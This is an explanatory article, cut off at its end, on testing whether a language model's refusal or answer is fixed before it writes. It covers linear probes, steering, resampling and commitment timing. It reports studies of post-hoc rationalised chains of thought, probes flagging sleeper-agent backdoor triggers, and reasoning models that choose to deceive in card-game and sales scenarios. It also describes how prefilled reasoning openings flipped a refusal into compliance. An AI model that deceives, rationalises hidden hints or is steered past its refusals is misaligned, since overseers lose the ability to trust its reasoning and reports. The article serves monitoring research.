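# Testing whether a language model's response is decided before it writes anything

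## What it means for a response to be decided in advance

A language model writes its response one piece at a time, but before it writes the first piece, it processes the whole prompt and computes a large set of numbers from it. Researchers can record these numbers and ask how much of the response they already determine, such as whether the model will refuse a request or which conclusion its written reasoning will reach. "Decided in advance" covers several different claims about these numbers, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

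The question matters to anyone who checks on a model by reading its reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the final answer, and an auditor would like to treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer. If the model had already settled on the answer, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning. It is not always a fault. A model that can answer an easy question directly is right to ignore a mistake in its chain of thought, even though its answer then no longer follows from the reasoning. It is more worrying when a model adopts an answer hinted at in the question and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs of this in the model's internal numbers before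 the reasoning starts.

A developer who could predict a behaviour could also stop it before the model writes its first word, or before an agent sends its first command. Predicting even an ordinary refusal could save time. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, reports that predicting a refusal from the prompt takes 58 milliseconds, while generating the response takes 2.6 seconds.

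### How a language model writes

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $r_1, \dots, r_T$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

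To get from tokens to probabilities, the model keeps a vector at each token, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

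where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention term has gone in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is the *state* there.

The MLP term comes from a small network inside the layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The attention term carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention computes a query, a key and a value at every token. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then combines their values, giving more weight to closer matches. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final token by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, rescales the results into probabilities, and draws a new token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

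In a small worked example from Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache*, the prompt is "Time flies". The model processes both tokens, stores their keys and values at every layer, and computes the probabilities for the third token from the state at the end of the prompt. If "fast" is chosen, only that token has to go through the layers in the next step, where it attends to "Time" and "flies" using their stored keys and values. These stored keys and values don't change, because a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens.

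The top-layer state at the end of the prompt therefore directly produces only the first token of the response. Any influence the prompt has on the fiftieth token comes through the stored keys and values or the text written in between. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the stored keys and values as the model's memory and the top-layer state as a summary of the current step. A model could work out a plan at the last prompt token and pass it on through the keys and values stored there, or it could leave the later text undecided and return to the user's words when it produces the fiftieth token.

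### The pre-response position

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. A template joins the messages and adds markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that the template usually ends with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models have no such tokens, so their prompts end where the user's message ends.

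The *pre-response position* is the last token of this formatted prompt, and its state produces the first token the model writes. In most chat models, this last token is boilerplate that is identical in every conversation. It is a good place to look because, before the first layer, its vector is the same whether the user asked for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe, so anything in its later state that distinguishes the two requests has come in through attention. *COSMIC* (2025), which searches for the internal signature of refusal, collects states at the last five tokens after the user's instruction for a similar reason: these tokens carry little content of their own, and the model is by then preparing its first output token.

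A model that reasons first writes a chain of thought before its reply. The pre-response position is still the end of the prompt, but much more text now separates it from the outcome. Cox and colleagues end their prompts with "Let's think step by step:" and read the model's state at the colon. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue that a plain chat model must decide whether to refuse before its first token, because that token already starts the reply with "Sorry" or "Sure". A reasoning model, they say, could decide at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the chain of thought, or when it moves from the chain of thought to the reply.

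The argument about plain chat models needs a small qualification, because a first word of "Sure" makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has an annotation category for refusals that open by complying, with the example of a response that offers help and then declines part of what the user wanted.

### Four claims about one refusal

One of the prompts in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments asks the model to teach someone to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. Suppose that a reasoning model refuses. Someone who calls the refusal decided in advance could mean any of these:

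1. *Predictable.* A person or program that sees only the text of the prompt can tell that the model will refuse.
2. *Decodable.* A simple classifier can tell it from the model's state at the pre-response position.
3. *Used.* The model relies on that information in that state, so that changing it would change what the model does.
4. *Fixed.* The model will refuse whatever it writes on the way to its reply.

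The claims get harder to establish as the list goes on, and at no step does one bring the next with it.

A response can be **predictable** from the prompt alone. The words "identity theft" are a strong hint that a program could pick up without access to the model's internal state. But an answer that follows from the text may still be hard to read from that state. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 1,040 logic puzzles with several candidate answers each. The model solved 98.7% of them when it could write out its reasoning, so anyone able to solve the puzzles could have predicted nearly all of its answers from the text. Yet a classifier reading the model's state at the end of the prompt picked the eventual answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. The answer may still have been present in a form this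 classifier could not read, and Han and colleagues do not conclude that it was absent.

Researchers usually test whether a response is **decodable** with a *linear probe*. They run the model on many prompts, record its state $h$ at a chosen layer, and label each prompt by whether the model went on to refuse. They then fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for refusals and low otherwise. A cruder method sets $w$ to the average state over refused prompts minus the average over accepted ones, which is called the *difference-in-means direction*. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the label from information that the model never combined, a risk noted in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

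The standard measure of a probe's success is *AUROC*, the chance that the probe gives a random refused prompt a higher score than a random accepted one. Guessing yields 0.5, and perfect separation yields 1.0.

Decodability can be enough for an alarm that warns of misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then misbehave. The researchers built a difference-in-means direction from generic material, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. This direction identified the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that the states of triggered and untriggered prompts were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction still works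 as an alarm, but its success is weak evidence about how the misbehaviour comes about.

The refusal example has the same problem. If most of the refused prompts in the training set concern crime, a probe that detects crime will correctly flag the identity-theft request, even if what it detects has nothing to do with the refusal. Networks encode plenty of information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained small networks on artificial tasks and found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was distributed through the data as random noise.

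A probe may also be detecting only the next word. Han and colleagues tested this partway through the written reasoning, just before the model named a wrong candidate. Their probes identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The decision to refuse is hard to separate from the next word, because refusals tend to open with the same few words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe for refusals in which the model says it lacks the knowledge to answer, and worked out which output tokens the probe's direction favours. The top ten were all forms of "as", a common first word of such refusals.

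To find out whether the model **uses** what the probe reads, researchers have to change the model's internal state. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the state while the model runs, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. In *activation patching*, they save the state from a run on one prompt and insert it, or only its component along some direction, into a run on another prompt. If a state saved from the identity-theft request makes the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, the state carries something that can cause refusal. Measuring how much of a prompt's effect passes through that one state requires the formal tools of causal mediation.

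Both kinds of result can be misleading. Removing the information may change nothing because the model holds a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Steering may work by changing several things at once, or through a process the model does not normally use. It may also break the model's reasoning and leave it guessing, which would reverse about half of all yes-or-no answers. To check for this, Cox and colleagues compare their steering with a push of the same size in a random direction.

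Yamaguchi and colleagues supplied the first sentence of the chain of thought for the identity-theft prompt and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, continue 15 times from each of two openings. They scored the replies from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The average was 0.00 when the reasoning began with the remark that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", and 0.98 when it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The model had produced both openings itself in earlier reasoning. The prompt and the model's state at the end of it were the same in both cases, so the outcome was not yet fixed at that point. The researchers had picked this prompt from a group whose outcome was known to depend on the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often refusals are still undecided when the reasoning begins.

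An answer can be easy to decode and respond to steering, yet still change when the reasoning changes. On a task about spotting anachronisms, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher in all five models. Steering along the probe's direction also changed answers more often than steering in random directions did. But when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

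"Whatever it writes" should cover only continuations that the model has a real chance of producing by itself. An experimenter who inserts three paragraphs of fluent instructions for identity theft can probably get many models to write a fourth, but few people would conclude from this that the refusal was undecided. Even with this limit, a fixed outcome does not prove that the decision was already present in the model's state at the pre-response position. As Yamaguchi and colleagues note, a model may decide during its reasoning and still reach the same outcome every time.

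### The state is a function of the prompt

The model computes its state $h$ at the pre-response position only from the prompt $x$. Any random sampling of tokens happens afterwards. So once the prompt is known, the state adds nothing to what anyone could in principle predict about the response $R$. In the notation of information theory, $I(R; h \mid x) = 0$.

The state at the top layer loses no information about the prompt either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between their final states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so small that randomly chosen starting parameters have probability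 zero of falling in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct parameters that give the two prompts different final states. They also show that training by gradient descent does not move the parameters into the small set. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts had the same state. The proof does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, which could in principle make two states identical.

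Together, these results mean that a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the entire prompt from the top-layer state, and then predict whatever the prompt allows anyone to predict. We therefore know before running any experiment that the state "contains" the coming refusal, just as it contains the third letter of the user's second word. Experiments can show how the information is arranged, for example whether a linear probe can read the refusal, at which layer, and on kinds of prompt absent from the probe's training data. They can also show whether the model uses the information. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the same distinction between the information being present and how it is arranged or used.

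This is why a probe needs a *text baseline*, a predictor that sees only the words. In small symbolic worlds described in the prompt, Sion tried to read from a model's state how a path the model had not chosen would continue. On 293 pairs of cases, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline given the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Because a probe has no information beyond what is in the text, one that beats its baseline shows that the model has already done some interpretive work that the baseline did not do. A stronger baseline might close the gap.

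The proof also complicates experiments on minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single word, because the two prompts will produce different states whether or not the planned responses differ.

### Why the likeliest token is not enough

The simplest way to generate text is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. The prompt determines the first token, the prompt and the first token determine the second, and so on to the end, so the whole response, including any refusal, is settled before it starts. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a greedy response stopped halfway and restarted from there will reach the same answer, because each step repeats the choice made before. Repeating this test at every token would make the answer look "already decided" at all of them, but would show only that the procedure is deterministic.

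The way out is to ask about probabilities. The chance that a model refuses a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that count as refusals:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{refusals}} P(r \mid x).$$

The prompt also fixes the probability of a refusal, but that probability can be 0.99 or 0.5, and calling the refusal decided makes sense only in the first case.

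When the possible answers are few and short, researchers can compute such probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues did so for yes-or-no questions, using the log-odds

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where a value of 2 corresponds to about 88% for yes. They followed $\delta$ through responses by Qwen3-4B in which the verdict came at the end. On average it settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before that answer could be read in the text. It settled just as firmly on some wrong answers, so it measures the model's leaning and not the truth. Steering moved $\delta$ a little but did not reliably change the answer that the model wrote.

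A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, some of which begin by agreeing to help. To estimate the probability of a refusal, researchers have to let the model answer the same prompt many times, using random sampling, and count the refusals.

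## Sampling the same prompt many times

Repeated sampling estimates the probability $p(x)$ that a model shows some behaviour, such as refusing, on prompt $x$. If that probability is 0.5, no measurement taken before the response can predict which way a particular run will go.

This puts a ceiling on every predictor that works before the response, including a probe. For any one prompt the best strategy is to guess the more common outcome, and that guess is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Over a set of prompts, the best possible accuracy is the mean of these values:

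$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\big].$$

Access to the model's state doesn't raise the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, because the prompt determines that state. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, express the same limit as the lowest error any classifier can reach, which is the mean of $\min(p, 1-p)$.

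A second number measures how much the choice of prompt matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from random sampling on each question. For a yes-or-no behaviour with mean rate $m$, the total variance is $m(1-m)$, so the share set by the prompt is

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x(p(x))}{m(1-m)}.$$

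It is 1 if every prompt always produces the same outcome, and 0 if all prompts have the same rate.

Suppose that a model refuses 45 prompts with probability 0.98, another 45 with probability 0.02, and the remaining 10 with probability 0.5. The mean rate is 0.5, and

$$A_{\max} = 0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.932, \qquad S = \frac{0.9 \times 0.48^2}{0.25} \approx 0.83.$$

Both numbers look like those of a model that decides in advance, even though this model decides nothing in advance on ten of the prompts. Those ten account for 5.0 of the 6.8 percentage points of unavoidable error. They are even harder to detect from AUROC, because a predictor that ranks the prompts perfectly by their refusal rate would still score 0.975.

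The ceiling can be high even when the share is zero. If a model refuses each prompt with probability 0.95, the ceiling is 0.95 because each refusal is nearly certain, and the share is zero because the differences between the prompts don't affect the probability of refusal.

### Too few samples make a model look decided

Researchers can't observe $p(x)$ directly, so they estimate it with $\hat p$, the fraction observed in $n$ responses to the prompt. Small samples make responses look more settled than they are. With only one response per prompt, $\hat p$ is always 0 or 1, so the ceiling and the share both equal 1 whatever the model does.

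The error shrinks slowly with more samples for prompts near $p = 0.5$, where it matters most. At $p = 0.5$, the true value of $\max(p, 1-p)$ is 0.5, but the average value of $\max(\hat p, 1-\hat p)$ is 0.69 with 5 samples, 0.59 with 20 and 0.56 with 50. In the example above, five samples per prompt would raise the estimated ceiling from 0.932 to 0.951, almost entirely because of the ten open prompts. Ushio and colleagues proved that the estimated error rate, which is one minus the estimated ceiling, is never too high on average. The average gap between the estimate and the true value shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for prompts with $p$ well away from 0.5, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. Their bound is much tighter than the one in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), which estimated $p$ by asking many people to label the same item.

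Sampling inflates the variance of the observed rates by $p(1-p)/n$ on average, so the share can be corrected exactly by subtracting the mean of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from that variance. The ceiling has no exact correction, but a researcher can bracket it with an estimate that tends to be too low, by choosing the more common outcome from half of the samples and testing that guess on the other half.

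### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The runs combined five random seeds with four temperatures. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Another language model judged each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

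Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the fraction of its responses that fall in the most common category. The mean index over all prompts measures the ceiling for three outcomes instead of two. It ranged from 0.938 to 0.965 across the models, but between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced more than one kind of response.

These ceilings should be compared with the accuracy of guessing "refusal" for every prompt. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time, so the best possible predictor would beat that guess by only 1.3 points. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and had a ceiling of 96.5%, so the gain would be 18 points. A probe with 93% accuracy would therefore be nearly worthless on Qwen3 8B but quite informative on Gemma 3 12B.

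The unstable prompts were also spread very unevenly across topics. When Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, the 112 about copyrighted material had a mean index of 0.568 and the 15 about self-harm had a mean of 0.990, so an average over both groups would not represent either one.

Judging errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction, because a wrong label can make a settled prompt look open. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled, and when Larsen kept only those responses, the fraction of prompts with mixed outcomes fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Greedy decoding is also less deterministic in practice than in theory. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding, which can differ from run to run when graphics processors handle many requests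 together.

### Resampling from a cut text

The same test works on a partly written response. An experimenter can keep the first $k$ sentences and have the model write the rest many times. The fraction of these completions that show the behaviour estimates $p_k$, the probability of the behaviour given the prompt and those $k$ sentences. This probability starts at $p_0 = p(x)$ and ends at 0 or 1, and the outcome is settled once it stops changing.

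Averaged over all the sentences the model might write next, $p_{k+1}$ equals $p_k$. This limits how much the later text can change the outcome. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.98, the chance that $p_k$ ever falls to 0.5 or below is at most 4%, because at least half of the runs that fall that low would end without a refusal, and only 2% of all runs end that way.

Some researchers use a test that takes less compute, in which they stop the model at the cut and make it answer at once. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this forced answer from the expected final outcome. The forced answer can predictably improve or get worse as the reasoning continues, whereas the expected final outcome already takes the rest of the reasoning into account. For example, a model halfway through a sum may give a poor forced answer and still be almost certain to finish correctly.

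In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the model's scores for the possible answers at the end of each reasoning step. The scores often jumped to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. So the reasoning after the jump often doesn't change the answer, but the jump itself happens during the reasoning.

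### Fixing the reasoning before a refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues used resampling to test whether refusals depend on the chain of thought. For each of 2,446 prompts, they had four reasoning models each write five chains of thought, and then five replies to each chain. If refusal depended only on the prompt, replies to the same chain would vary as much as replies to different chains.

They varied less. The average standard deviation of the compliance scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell as follows once the chain of thought was fixed:

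| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three drops are hard to interpret because the two columns use different sample sizes. The left column uses up to 25 replies per prompt and the right column uses five per chain, and small samples understate the spread of rare outcomes. For an outcome that occurs 2% of the time, the standard deviation of five replies is on average about half that of 25, even if the reasoning makes no difference. The fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for the difference in sample size to explain.

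Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For the identity-theft request described earlier, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten continuations of each of five chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. All ten continuations of a given chain received the same score, and the five chains scored 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the outcome was settled by the end of the reasoning.

To find where in the reasoning the outcome became settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and resampled ten times from each cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome varied between chains of reasoning but hardly at all within one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it shrank gradually. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate the output of a larger model, while GPT-OSS-20B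 had reinforcement learning with explicit safety training. The researchers suggest that a model trained by imitation may learn to write what looks like deliberation without using it to decide. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't establish that the training caused the difference.

The opening sentences that led to refusal tended to mention the person asking. For a request to create a hoax website that would cause panic, the opening "the user is asking me to create" led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while "I need to create" led to an average score of 0.60. Openings taken from this model had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model. Some openings did not determine the outcome. Continuations of one about stealing personal information averaged 0.48, with scores spread widely above and below that.

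Early settling does not seem limited to one model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* finds that reasoning after the first 20% of the chain rarely changes the final decision.

### The sentence where deception becomes likely

Deceptive answers seem to become likely later in the reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone would benefit them, without telling them to deceive. In a card game, for example, the model lays cards face down and announces their rank. The programs running the situations track the true state, so they can label most lies automatically. The labels are cruder in a maze task, where any advice that departs from the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map.

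From each starting state, Merrill and Srivastava sampled until they had one honest and one deceptive response. They then cut the reasoning at about 15 places, sampled 50 continuations from each, and searched for a sentence that raised the probability of deception by more than 0.3. Such a sentence appeared in 58.2% of the deceptive responses by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but only 16.0% of those by GPT-OSS-20B. The first such sentence came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model.

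How often these jumps occurred depended as much on the situation as on the model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a jump of this size in 78.3% of its deceptive responses as a car salesman, but in only 4.1% as a job candidate negotiating an offer. A response without a jump may have drifted towards deception in small steps, or deception may have been likely from the start. Every starting state in the experiment had produced both deceptive and non-deceptive responses, which excluded states where the model always lies or never does. The experiment therefore shows where the change happens when both outcomes are possible, but not how common such cases are.

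Fifty continuations are enough to detect large jumps. The standard error is at most 0.071 for each estimate and about 0.1 for the difference between two estimates, so a difference of 0.3 is about three standard errors. In a check on 100 card-game responses, estimates from 50 continuations differed from estimates from 100 continuations by 0.033 on average, and estimates from 10 differed by 0.103. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 100 continuations, so the true errors are somewhat larger.

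People reading the text could usually see the change too. Merrill and Srivastava showed five workers each of 100 excerpts that stopped just before the critical sentence. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of the excerpts, compared with 78.7% when the sentence was included. In these cases the change in the odds largely coincided with something the model wrote.

### The model's own odds on its verdict

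Resampling every sentence takes a lot of computation. Merrill and Srivastava needed 94.1 million continuations, which took about six weeks on 24 graphics processors. For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues use a measure that needs less, the log-odds $\delta$. It compares the probabilities of complete phrases such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no" at every token. This is a form of the forced-answer test, since it measures which verdict the model would be more likely to write if it had to give one immediately.

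They define the *answer onset* $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ as the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the text. The *commitment time* is the first earlier token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that it never switches sides again before the onset:

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : |\delta_t| \ge 2 \text{ and } \delta_s \text{ favours the eventual answer for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}.$$

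The *lead* is $\tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$. These definitions can be applied only after the model has finished its response.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on four sets of questions, using greedy decoding. The basic task is to determine whether the sum of four numbers is even, with a response of five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity and the verdict. The second set changes the instructions and line labels, and the third replaces "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". The fourth task is to determine whether one sum is greater than another. Each parity set had 96 responses, and the comparison set had 64. All four leads are positive, but subtracting each lead from its onset shows when the preference settled. The last column shows the result of the same subtraction for a second run with stricter control of the output format.

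| Task | Answer onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Preference settles at token | Same, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| Parity, new instructions | 53.8 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| Parity, new answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 47.8 |
| Comparison | 36.6 | 31.1 | about 5 | 28.8 |

In the parity tasks, the preference settled 24 to 34 tokens into the response, not before it. It typically settled even later, with a median lead of only 9 or 10 tokens. Part of that lead comes from where the program checks for the answer. In the basic task, the line before the verdict must already contain "even" or "odd", so a human reader can tell the answer a few tokens before the program detects it.

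The comparison task looks like a better candidate for an early decision, because the preference settled about five tokens in. In the stricter run, however, it took nearly 29 tokens to settle. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating any particular lead as a general property of the model.

They tested a simple rule that stopped as soon as $\delta$ reached 2 in either direction without a recent change of sign, which on average happened within the first token. In the parity tasks, the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual verdict only 51% or 52% of the time, so the early odds were lopsided but didn't usefully predict the verdict. In the comparison task, the favoured answer matched 95% of the time.

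The model answered all 288 parity questions correctly. Anyone who sampled whole responses would presumably have seen the correct verdict nearly every time and concluded that the prompt settled the outcome. The prompt did make the outcome all but certain, because the model could reliably do the sum. But the model still had to write out the sum before its preference for a verdict was informative.

In Zhang and colleagues' steering test, the strongest push moved $\delta$ the intended way in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, compared with a typical distance from an even split of about 2.6. The favoured answer switched in 1.6% of cases, and none of the model's written verdicts changed. Because the shift was so small, the test provides little evidence about whether the model uses the direction they steered along.

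### Which state carries the outcome

Sampling can show that an outcome is settled by a given point in the text, but not which internal state encodes it. A model that stores its decision at the last prompt token and one that processes the user's words again at every step could both refuse 98% of the time, and their samples would look alike. Cutting the response short and resampling doesn't distinguish them either, because each added sentence changes both the text and the model's internal states.

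To look for a mechanism, Merrill and Srivastava first tried to predict the critical sentences in a situation that the predictor had not seen during training. Predictors based on words did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of at most 0.544, while those based on the model's final-layer state reached 0.645 to 0.714. They then replaced the outputs of 0.8% to 8.3% of the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer, with outputs from an honest continuation. This lowered the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game, depending on the model, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other situations.

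The effect on freely written responses was smaller. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, steering the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. These interventions act at the sentence where deception becomes likely, usually more than halfway through the reasoning, so they do not show what the model's state at the end of the prompt contributes to deception.

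## Predicting refusals from the state before the response

To build a refusal probe, researchers record the model's state on thousands of prompts and let the model respond. A judge, usually another language model, labels each response as a refusal or not. The researchers train the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the rest. Many use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the prompts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

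In *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, a probe at the first token of the assistant's turn predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy on held-out prompts. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the model's overall refusal rate and how well the prompt's text predicts its refusals. The choice of layer also matters a little. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei trained a probe at each of 29 layers and reported the best one. Kazei notes that taking the best of many layers tends to produce a small apparent advantage even when the state adds nothing.

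### Why the label must come from behaviour

Many datasets already label prompts as harmful or benign, so a researcher can train a probe on those labels without collecting responses. Such a probe learns to recognise harmful requests, which it can do even when the language model has had very little training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* follows probes of this kind through the training of a language model. Their AUROC was already about 0.9 near the very start, when the network had learned almost nothing and its state could not have encoded a coming refusal. Probably a few words separate the harmful prompts from the benign ones, and even an untrained network's internal state carries information about which words are in the prompt.

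A prompt's harmfulness can also be a poor guide to whether a trained model refuses it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones, many of which resemble harmful requests. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the benign ones. If they had used harmfulness as the label for refusal, most of Qwen3-8B's labels on the harmful prompts would have been wrong. They chose difficult prompts because the more cautious models refuse nearly everything in several standard tests, which leaves few cases of compliance to compare.

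### Four reasoning models at the start of their thinking

For the probe, Ri and colleagues enlarged the benign pool to 6,750 prompts and generated one response to each prompt in both pools. Four safety classifiers judged only the final reply, not the preceding thinking, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three labeled it one. The probe was a logistic regression on the 100 directions along which the model's final-layer state varied most.

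They read the state at the first token of the thinking, one step after the pre-response position, so the model has already written one token. As a control, they trained a second classifier whose only input was the identity of that token. The table gives the AUROC of both classifiers on the two pools combined.

| Model | Refused, harmful pool | Refused, benign pool | Probe | First word only | Perfect harm detector |
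|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 | 0.60 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 | 0.61 |

The last column is a calculation from the refusal rates, not a result from the paper. It shows the AUROC of a detector that identifies each prompt's pool perfectly and uses no other information, assuming that the refusal rates for the original 2,885 benign prompts also hold for the enlarged pool. All four probes score far above it, so they do more than separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

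Ri and colleagues also scored the pools separately. Every prompt in the harmful pool is harmful, so a probe cannot tell refusals from compliances there just by detecting that a prompt is harmful. Qwen3-8B's combined score of 0.971 falls outside their headline range of 0.84 to 0.95, so that range presumably describes the separate scores. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on refusals and compliances, ranged from 0.763 to 0.878.

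The control rules out only a narrow explanation. Olmo's score of exactly 0.500, with no spread, is what one would expect if its thinking always began with the same word, since that word would carry no information about the outcome. The words of the prompt might predict the outcome, but Ri and colleagues report no baseline that uses them. Each pool combines several datasets with very different refusal rates. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the prompts in one benign dataset and 3.0% of those in another, so a predictor that only recognised each dataset's style would beat guessing. The experiment therefore shows that the refusal is decodable, but not how much the probe improves on a good predictor that uses only the prompt's text.

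Kazei did make that comparison, for a different kind of refusal. The task was to predict, for 784 factual questions, whether a small model would decline to answer or give a wrong answer. Kazei compared the probe at the pre-response position with four baselines. One used the words of the question, and the others used numerical features such as its length, with or without labels for its subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, within the variation between test folds, but it was 18 to 25 points on two other question sets. These baselines are simple, and a large language model given the same questions might close some of the gap.

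### Where in the prompt the signal appears

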